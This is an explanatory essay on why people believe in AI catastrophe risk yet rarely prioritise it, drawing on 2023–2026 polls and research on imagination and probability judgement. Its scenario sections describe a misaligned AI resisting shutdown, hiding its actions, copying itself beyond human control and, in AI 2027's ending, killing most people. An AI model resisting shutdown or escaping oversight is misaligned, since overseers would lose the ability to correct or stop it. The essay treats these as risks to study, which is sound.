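# Why the public struggles to take AI catastrophe seriously: imagination, denial and the framing of risk

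## What is meant by an AI catastrophe, and by taking it seriously?

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. The term is a little broader than existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. For example, a plague designed with the help of AI that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe even if civilisation recovered.

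Computer scientists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have warned of AI catastrophe for years. Many of them also complain that the public hears the warning, sometimes agrees with it, and carries on as before. Proposed explanations range from the limits of imagination to denial. These explanations are hard to judge without knowing what the warning is and what someone would have to do to count as taking it seriously.

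The best-known version of the warning is a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. “Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority,” the Center wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), placing that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war as a danger to whole societies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed the statement, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader of Meta did. The statement was deliberately short. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. But in keeping it short, the Center left out any explanation of how AI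 would kill people.

### The disasters people warn of

Fuller accounts usually describe deliberate misuse, a loss of control, or a gradual surrender of human power.

Misuse is the easiest to explain, because it has a human culprit. Someone wants to release a pathogen or cripple a power grid, and an AI system supplies knowledge or labour they lack. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review chaired by Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts. Someone with instructions would still face practical barriers to producing a weapon, and the same experts find it difficult to say how large those barriers are.

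Most people who complain about public indifference have the second scenario, loss of control, in mind. In this scenario, AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The usual account starts with how developers make these systems. They train a system rather than write out its behaviour line by line, and it can learn something slightly different from what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what people intended.

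This gap is harmless in a game, but the worry is about the same gap in a system far more capable than the people overseeing it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell explains that such a system might resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death, because it cannot achieve its objective while it is off. A catastrophe does not require malice either. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark points out that humans drove the West African black rhino to extinction because they wanted to use its habitat and horns for their own purposes.

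For any of this to happen, AI systems must be able to hide what they are doing, plan over long periods and resist attempts to stop them. They must also tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and someone must have deployed them where they can do damage. Experts disagree about each of these conditions. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and his colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed could not cause a loss of control, but their evidence ends before December 2025, and the field changes quickly.

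Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route that needs no rebellion and no sudden jump in ability. Their starting point is that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. In the United States about 60 per cent of national income goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Suppose now that AI does most work better and more cheaply:

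1. Firms that keep humans in charge lose ground to firms that do not, and money stops flowing mainly to workers.
2. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to care what their citizens want.
3. Companies use their new wealth to influence law and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to win back either.

In the milder version, people stay comfortable and growth figures are strong, but humans gradually lose influence over the economy. In the severe version, people can no longer afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. Anyone who expects progress to stall for a decade or two has less reason to accept the later steps in these scenarios.

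These differences matter for the psychology because a person who tells a pollster that AI might destroy humanity could be picturing a terrorist using AI, a machine that people can't control, a gradual loss of people's role in the economy, or a scene from a film.

### The complaint and its authors

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris argued in a 2016 TED talk that people seem "unable to marshal an appropriate emotional response to the dangers that lie ahead" (summarised in Davey's *Sam Harris TED Talk*, 2016). In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines aliens emailing humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and getting an out-of-office reply (a joke retold in TIME's *Stuart Russell*). Tegmark compared the reaction to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which the world fails to deflect a comet, and said the most influential responses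 were denial, mockery and resignation. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI, describes a first reaction of "ridicule, denial and disbelief" in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, and adds that most people who learn of the danger then carry on with their days.

These four sources discuss different groups of people. Harris is talking about his audience and himself. Russell, at least in his 2019 article, criticizes AI researchers and commentators, and Tegmark finds denial among experts on AI safety as well as lay people. Only PauseAI focuses mainly on ordinary people, and its page is advice for campaigners. None of the four measured how the public responds to warnings about AI. All of them also assume that the danger is large, which people unmoved by the warnings may doubt.

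In a more recent version of the complaint, people believe the warning. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post from October, describes its reader learning that a safety researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, then asking a chatbot to draft an email within the hour. The post is a good illustration, but it changes the complaint. Harris feared that people felt too little, whereas here they may feel plenty without changing what they do.

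### Five things that “taking it seriously” can mean

Much of the confusion goes away once the possible meanings stand apart:

1. having heard of the danger;
2. thinking it likely, or at least likely enough to matter;
3. feeling worried about it;
4. ranking it above other issues;
5. acting on it, by writing to a politician, say, or giving money, or letting it decide a vote.

Imagine that Denise runs the dispatch desk of a school-bus company in Ohio. She has read about the extinction statement and seen interviews with two of its signatories. If pressed for a number, she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in her grandson's lifetime at about one in ten. The thought bothers her, and one night it kept her awake. But she lists the price of health insurance, her mother's care and the state of the county's roads as the issues that matter most to her, and she votes accordingly. She has never written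 to anyone about AI, and she uses a chatbot at work to word her replies to angry parents.

Denise passes the first three tests and fails the last two. She would tell a survey that she is worried about AI, but she would not name it among her top issues. Both answers would be accurate. Whether she is making a mistake depends on how well founded her one-in-ten estimate is and on whether anything she could do would help.

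People can also meet a later item on the list without meeting an earlier one. In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris told his audience that he could not summon the right emotional response himself. He believed in the danger and was acting on that belief by warning them, but he did not feel it. The company heads who signed the extinction statement are a stranger case, because they acted by signing it but also run the firms that build the systems in question. Tegmark's explanation, given a month before the statement, is that the companies are in a race and none can pause alone. So a gap between belief and conduct need not come from a failure to grasp the danger.

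### Feeling, calculation and attention

A distinction from the psychology of risk helps explain Harris's predicament. Risk perception is a person's judgement of how dangerous something is, and people can reach that judgement by calculation or by feeling. They calculate by considering both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. PauseAI does this when it argues that a 1 per cent chance of losing all 8 billion people on Earth should count for as much as the certain death of 80 million. By contrast, a person on a high ledge feels afraid before estimating the odds of a fall, and may still feel afraid after checking that the railing is sound.

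People's estimates of a risk often don't match how afraid they feel. Many people know that flying is safer than driving but still feel nervous on a plane. With AI the mismatch can run the other way, so that people estimate a frightening risk but feel calm. A PauseAI writer suggests that a superintelligent machine doesn't trigger the fears that evolution gave us, such as the fear of heights or of large animals with sharp teeth. That is plausible, but experts also disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, so people who feel little fear may simply not trust the estimates.

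Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples or images of it come to mind. After a week of news about a plane crash, flying seems more dangerous, although the odds of a crash have hardly changed. PauseAI and Tegmark both mention availability in passing, but they use it differently. PauseAI argues that people have no example of human extinction to recall because nobody can ever have seen it. Tegmark applies the idea to experts, who overlook a larger threat because they are focused on the immediate one.

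Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks among a person's priorities. It is separate from belief. Denise's estimate of one in ten would stay the same even if she never thought about AI again. Headlines that report mass alarm often confuse the two. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported on a Politico poll in September 2026, but the figure in its title measured what people thought possible, not how often they thought about it.

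Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to emphasize, and it can change how people respond even when the facts are the same. The extinction statement is an example. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls that he signed it because of the comparison in its second half. He groups AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as a risk that deserves effort but not panic, and he does not think that AI threatens human extinction. But the New York Times and the BBC led with the word "extinction". Schneier was surprised by the coverage, conceded that he should have paid more attention to that word, and resolved to stop signing group statements.

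## Do people in fact dismiss the danger?

Most people do not dismiss the danger when pollsters ask about it. In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans told one pollster that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, and 63 per cent told another that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Yet in June of that year, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. There is therefore more support for the claim that people carry on as before than for the claim that they don't believe the warning. All of these figures depend on how the question was asked, and a change of wording can more than double the number of people who seem alarmed.

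### The polls of 2023 and 2024

On 2 and 3 June, shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) showed the statement to 2,407 American adults recruited online. After adjusting the results to match the adult population, it estimated that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. It cautioned that people who agree with a statement like this may not support any particular policy.

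The same people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 per cent, but a minority with very high estimates pulled it up. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was 15 per cent, so half of American adults put the chance at roughly that or higher. This is above the median among AI researchers, which Rethink Priorities cites as 5 to 10 per cent.

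In their daily lives, about 68 per cent of them worried only a little, or not at all, about the negative effects of AI. The figure was 72 per cent in a similar survey of 2,444 adults that April (Rethink Priorities, 2023). The question covered every bad effect of AI, including lost jobs, so daily worry about extinction was presumably even less common. In the April survey, expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry better than a belief in extinction did. Rethink Priorities suggests that people find it easier to picture losing a job than the end of humanity, and may feel more able to do something about losing a job.

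On 3 April the polling firm YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults "how concerned, if at all," they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. When YouGov (2023) put the question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, the total was 43 per cent. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a lower total, 36 per cent, for nearly the same wording, from a survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024. Among people in that survey who said they knew a great deal about AI, the figure was 49 per cent, which suggests that concern is not limited to the uninformed.

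Without first mentioning AI, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024 to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9 per cent of British adults would name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37 per cent for pandemics and 25 per cent for asteroids and other dangers from space.

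### The levels of autumn 2026

By September 2026 the danger was headline news. Current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were publicly warning that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive had called for slower development. Between 13 and 15 September, Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news organisation Politico. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate risk. The 63 per cent in the headlines is the sum of these three groups.

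Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, reports the highest level of concern. In it, 38 per cent were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos shows how extinction compares with other fears about AI. As The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports, the pollsters asked whether the growth of AI brought a high risk of various harms:

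- 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems;
- 65 per cent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs;
- 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI;
- 54 per cent saw a high risk of greater economic inequality;
- 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

Extinction came last, but a third of the country still believes the risk of it is high, which is a lot of people. In the same poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, while only 49 per cent called it bad for them personally.

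Many of these people worry more about how humans will use AI than about the loss of control that campaigners describe. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Similarly, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about how people would use them. So campaigners who talk only about loss of control are addressing the danger that most of the public fears less.

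In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent also had little or no trust in the people running AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. People might see the danger as worse because they distrust those in charge of it, or they might hear an AI company's warning as advertising. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that 25.4 per cent of French adults saw a marketing ploy in laboratory employees' warnings of extinction, while 49.2 per cent thought the employees sincerely believed them.

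### Believing it without ranking it

The clearest evidence that people can believe in the danger without making it a priority comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6 per cent listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

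About 93 per cent (25 divided by 27) of voters who expected AI to end humanity did not count it among their two most important issues.

If 27 per cent of voters expected extinction and 25 per cent expected it without prioritising AI, only about 2 per cent both expected extinction and prioritised AI. About 4 per cent made AI a top issue without expecting extinction. So about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction prioritised AI (2 out of 27), compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else (4 out of 73). The magazine's figures are rounded, so the difference could easily be zero. Expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a political priority, and most of those who did prioritise it were presumably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

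The "don't care" in the magazine's title overstates this evidence. Each voter could choose only two issues, so someone who can't pay the rent may care about extinction and still choose two more pressing ones. Many of the 27 per cent may also have held their belief only weakly. It is easy to answer "likely" when a stranger asks about the distant future, and people can do so without having changed any of their plans.

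Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. American polls showed beforehand that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would raise the salience of AI in the same way.

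The June poll came before September's warnings, so its 6 per cent figure may be out of date. But voters' order of priorities had not changed much just before the November midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

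### What voters meant by rejecting data centres

At first sight, the midterms look like evidence against this. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, a total of 56 per cent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

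The gap between this 56 per cent and The Argument's 6 per cent doesn't show that concern grew ninefold in five months, because voters can call any number of things a major factor but can name only two top issues. Exit pollsters also asked about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, which people can dislike for many reasons besides AI. In the NBC poll, 76 per cent opposed a new one in their own community.

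*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers, reports some of those reasons. In their survey of 1,000 adults that August, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain in their own words, about 28 per cent mentioned harm to the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life (noise, for example) and 10 per cent higher utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. That group is broader than the people who fear a catastrophe, although one person in it wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale.

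PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that AP-NORC's September survey also found Americans had become more concerned about the environmental impact of AI over the previous year.

Still, fear of AI played some part in the vote. CBS found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centres, while people who thought it would help society were more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent both voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and rising energy prices. Data centres are one of the few parts of AI where people can protest in person, so they may attract opposition for several different reasons. The exit polls cannot separate these reasons, so the 56 per cent figure does not measure the share of Americans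 who voted to prevent extinction.

### Why the answers vary so much

Pollsters who all seem to be measuring the same fear have reported very different numbers:

| Source | Date and people | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023, US adults | AI extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023, US adults | The same within 50 years | 22% |
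| YouGov | April 2023, US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities | July–August 2024, British adults | Named AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction | 9% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026, US voters | Extinction from AI likely | 27% |
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll | September 2026, US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
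| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, US adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Pulse of NH, on the ABC poll | October 2026, US adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

Opinion did move over these three years, but much of the difference between the polls comes from their questions, because the same opinion can register as alarm in one poll and calm in another. Denise, the school-bus dispatcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, would probably tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, and might well tell Politico's pollsters that the risk is moderate. She would also tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely and ABC that the risk is not high.

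"Concerned" is especially ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could interpret YouGov's question in at least three ways: how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Almost anyone would find human extinction concerning if it happened. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 44 per cent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, against 70 per cent for nuclear weapons, but ranking the dangers by concern gave a somewhat different order from ranking them by likelihood.

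A weaker verb also raises the share of people who say they are worried. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked whether they worried that it *will* end the human race. When YouGov asked 1,287 adults in Britain in December 2025 whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 75 per cent said yes. That is close to Quinnipiac's figure, although the British poll was taken nine months earlier and in a different country.

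The answers a poll offers also matter. About four in ten of Politico's 63 per cent chose "moderate", an easy middle option for someone who isn't sure. Headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) depend on counting them. Without them the total is 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent who told ABC's pollsters that the risk was high, so the two polls disagree much less than their headlines suggest.

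A question is also easier to agree with if it sets no time limit. The 44 per cent in YouGov's poll could have been thinking of any point in the future, whereas Rethink Priorities' estimates of 9 and 22 per cent were for the next 10 and 50 years.

People are also more likely to cite AI when pollsters mention it first. In 2023, about 17 per cent of Britons picked AI from a list of possible causes of extinction, while a year later 9 per cent wrote it down unprompted. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 38 per cent picking it from the list and 58 per cent writing it down, probably because most people filled in all three blanks but ticked only about two boxes. That makes AI's higher share on the list more telling. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

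If fear of looking silly were widespread, people might also think that they were alone in their worry. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that the others do not. The April 2023 survey partly tests this. People guessed, on average, that 18 per cent of Americans thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely, and the median guess was 13 per cent, but only about 9 per cent actually thought so. If anything, people overestimated how many others shared the fear. This evidence is limited, because guessing percentages about a whole country is an odd task, and some people may have attributed to others a fear that they would not admit to themselves.

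Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to a statement whatever it says, may have inflated the 59 per cent who endorsed the extinction statement. Rethink Priorities varied the order of the answers, which helps with people who pick whatever comes first but not with people who tend to agree. Asking for a number avoids this problem, and the most common answer to that question was about 1 per cent.

Finally, some people form an opinion only when a pollster asks for one. Rethink Priorities calls these "pseudo-opinions" and suspected that its own results contained some. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that only 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48 per cent. Monmouth had offered fewer answer options and had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have sounded more frightening.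 The researchers could not say which difference mattered, but with a gap that large, many people probably had no settled attitude to report. Pollsters can address this problem only by asking the same question repeatedly, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare.

### Parties and countries

Republicans and Democrats were at first about equally concerned about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI. Clearer Thinking, using data from October 2025, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern.

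Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will cause human extinction, because concern has risen among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

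President Trump, who called the extinction risk a "hoax" on 14 September, may have widened the partisan gap, but he probably did not create it. Earlier in 2026, YouGov had already found 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans concerned that an unspecified technology would end the human race. The gap disappears among the most pessimistic. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the same share as among voters on the other side. Overall, 61 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 72 per cent of the others, so a majority of both camps takes the possibility seriously, at least by that measure.

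Public First asked the same questions in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that 55 to 65 per cent of people, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22 to 33 per cent thought the risk very low or non-existent. The United States, Canada, Britain and France were all near the top of the first range, with France at 62.3 per cent. Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried. The margin of error was 2.2 points, so the order of the top four means little. However, 17 per cent of Americans thought destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12 per cent across the six countries.

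Opinion about what to do was also similar across the six countries. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for pausing further development ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, while 30 to 40 per cent in each country preferred to press on. Opinion was more divided when the pollsters mentioned a drawback. In France, 42.6 per cent would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safer AI, and 40.2 per cent would not. All six countries are wealthy Western democracies, so the poll is not evidence of opinion in China or India.

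### Which of the five tests the public passes

Of the five meanings of taking the danger seriously, the second has the best support. Most Americans, and most people in five other Western countries, think an AI catastrophe is likely enough to matter. When polls asked stricter questions in 2026, between a quarter and a third of Americans called extinction likely or its risk high. Ridicule and disbelief, which PauseAI describes as the usual first reaction, are a minority response in these polls. In France, only 6.3 per cent ruled out any danger.

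It is harder to know whether people had heard of the danger before the pollster raised it, since a person can form an opinion during the interview. Even those who had heard of it may not have had it in mind. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found in autumn 2023 that 18 per cent of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50 per cent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

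The public passes the third test, worry, only in a weak sense. Large majorities say they are concerned, but the surveys that asked about worry in daily life found little of it. Those surveys date from 2023, and daily worry may well have risen since.

The public fails the fourth test, because AI ranked far behind the cost of living in June 2026 and was still well behind it in November.

The evidence on the fifth, action, is mixed. Voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures that limited data centre construction, according to the researchers in Talking Points Memo. But Denise could vote for a ban on data centres in Ohio because of her electricity bill, so the count doesn't show how many voters were acting on a fear of AI catastrophe.

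## Why is an AI catastrophe hard to imagine?

An AI catastrophe is hard to picture because it has never happened and because the people who warn of one describe several different events. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to think an event is more likely after imagining it, so a danger they can't picture may seem less likely than the evidence warrants.

In 2023 the median American gave extinction from AI higher odds than the median AI researcher did, which is a difficulty for this explanation. If a failure of imagination explains why people carry on as before, it probably has more effect on how the danger feels and how often they think about it than on the odds they give.

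### Experiments on imagining

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than students who imagined a Ford victory did, although they had learned nothing new about either man. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

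People who imagine an event might also think up reasons for it, and those reasons, rather than the imagining, could affect their predictions. Carroll therefore asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it, which suggests that ease of imagining is enough to affect predictions. The result isn't conclusive, because the students who were only asked to imagine the event may have thought up reasons too.

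In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues used an invented disease to test how the difficulty of picturing an event affects how likely it seems. Some students got symptoms that are easy to picture, such as fatigue and aching muscles (examples from Big Think's summary of the study), and others got vaguer ones, such as an inflamed liver. Some students only read the list, while others tried to imagine having the disease. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it less likely, as if they had taken the difficulty as a sign that it wouldn't happen.

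Imagining something can also change behaviour. Sherman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

Imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem more plausible, at least if the event stirs some emotion. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew, then combined the lists at random. Each student imagined 90 pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounters, such as meeting a certain friend at a certain ballpark with a phone in hand. The next day they imagined half of the encounters four times and the other half once, and rated the plausibility of all 90 on a five-point scale. Unpleasant encounters averaged 2.77 if imagined four times that day and 2.27 if imagined once. Pleasant ones averaged 2.81 and 2.47, and the difference for neutral ones was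 negligible. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to find the repeated encounters more arousing, which hints at a cause, but this is only a correlation among 30 people.

This result is awkward both for people who warn about AI and for people who ignore them. A safety researcher may imagine an AI takeover every working day, whereas Denise, the school-bus dispatcher, thinks of it a few times a year. The researcher would probably come to find it more plausible even without new evidence. The experiments give a reason to expect the two to disagree, but they can't show which of them is closer to the truth.

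### A danger with no agreed picture

Denise can picture a pandemic by remembering 2020, and a nuclear war by recalling photographs of Hiroshima. To picture an AI catastrophe, she has only the chatbot that softens her emails to angry parents, and perhaps a robot from a film.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public, argues that this lack of precedent is one reason warnings of extinction fail. People engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced one of the paper's examples, swarms of tiny machines taking human bodies apart.

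People who warn about AI make the problem worse by describing different disasters, from an engineered plague to a slow loss of economic power. They may all be right to worry, but someone who hears five different stories once each doesn't repeatedly imagine any of them. If Szpunar and Schacter's result carries over to AI, hearing one story five times would make a catastrophe seem more plausible than hearing five stories once, even though five separate routes to catastrophe are a better reason for concern.

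This effect may not carry over to an AI catastrophe, because the experiments dealt with elections, illnesses and meetings with acquaintances, all of which people have seen before in some form. The hard-to-picture disease is the closest match, and that result suggests that telling people to imagine the end of humanity without helping them picture it could make them think it less likely.

### The trouble with a detailed story

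A natural way to make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine is to describe one in detail. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own research until the systems surpass the staff and begin to pursue aims of their own. In one ending, the company slows down and a small group of people stays in control. In the other, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

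The detail attracted readers whom a one-sentence statement might not have reached. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it. But each detail that makes a story easier to picture is also one more thing that might not happen. This follows from what *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls the conjunction rule, which says that the probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that A happens.

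People easily break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that caused a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the average estimate was 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood, against 2.2 per cent for the flood alone. The second description gave the flood a cause and set it in a place where people expect disasters. Tversky and Kahneman's general point was that examples of a narrow category can be easier to imagine than examples of the wider category that contains it.

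An invented AI scenario shows how much probability a story can lose in this way:

1. By 2035, a company builds an AI system that is better than its own engineers at designing AI.
2. The system has learned an aim that the company did not intend.
3. The company's tests fail to reveal this.
4. The company lets the system run its computers with little supervision.
5. The system copies itself elsewhere, and people never regain control.

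Suppose each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. A reader can accept each step, because it is more likely than not. But the chance of the first two both happening is 49 per cent, and the chance of all five is about 17 per cent. Adding a sixth step at 70 per cent, in which the system releases a virus in the spring of 2036, makes the ending much easier to picture but lowers the total to 12 per cent.

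That total is the chance of this particular story, but a catastrophe could happen in other ways. If there were three more routes, each with a 10 per cent chance and all four were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − (0.83 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 39 per cent.

The real routes are not independent, because most of them need AI to become much more capable. If all four depended on the first step above, their combined chance could not exceed 70 per cent, and adding more routes that depended on it would not raise that limit. Showing that one month's events in *AI 2027* are implausible would therefore reduce the estimated risk very little, whereas showing that AI progress is about to stall would reduce it a lot.

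Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also give a result that is far too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave him roughly even odds at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but a candidate who clears the first few hurdles is stronger than he looked, so his odds at the later ones should go up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for over two decades, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The same applies to the five steps. If a company's tests had already missed a dangerous aim, the company would have little reason to supervise the system closely, so the fourth step might be 90 per cent likely. A sceptic can get almost any small number by adding steps without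 thinking hard about how they are connected.

Could a campaigner avoid all this by listing many routes, with an honest probability for each? Probably not. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told several hundred people recruited online that everyone had a 58 per cent chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. People then marked how likely this seemed on a slider without numbers, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100:

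| What people read, besides the 58 per cent total | Average judgement |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea causes all the infections | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea cause them | 61 |
| Seven kinds of flea cause them, with the probability for each | 48 |

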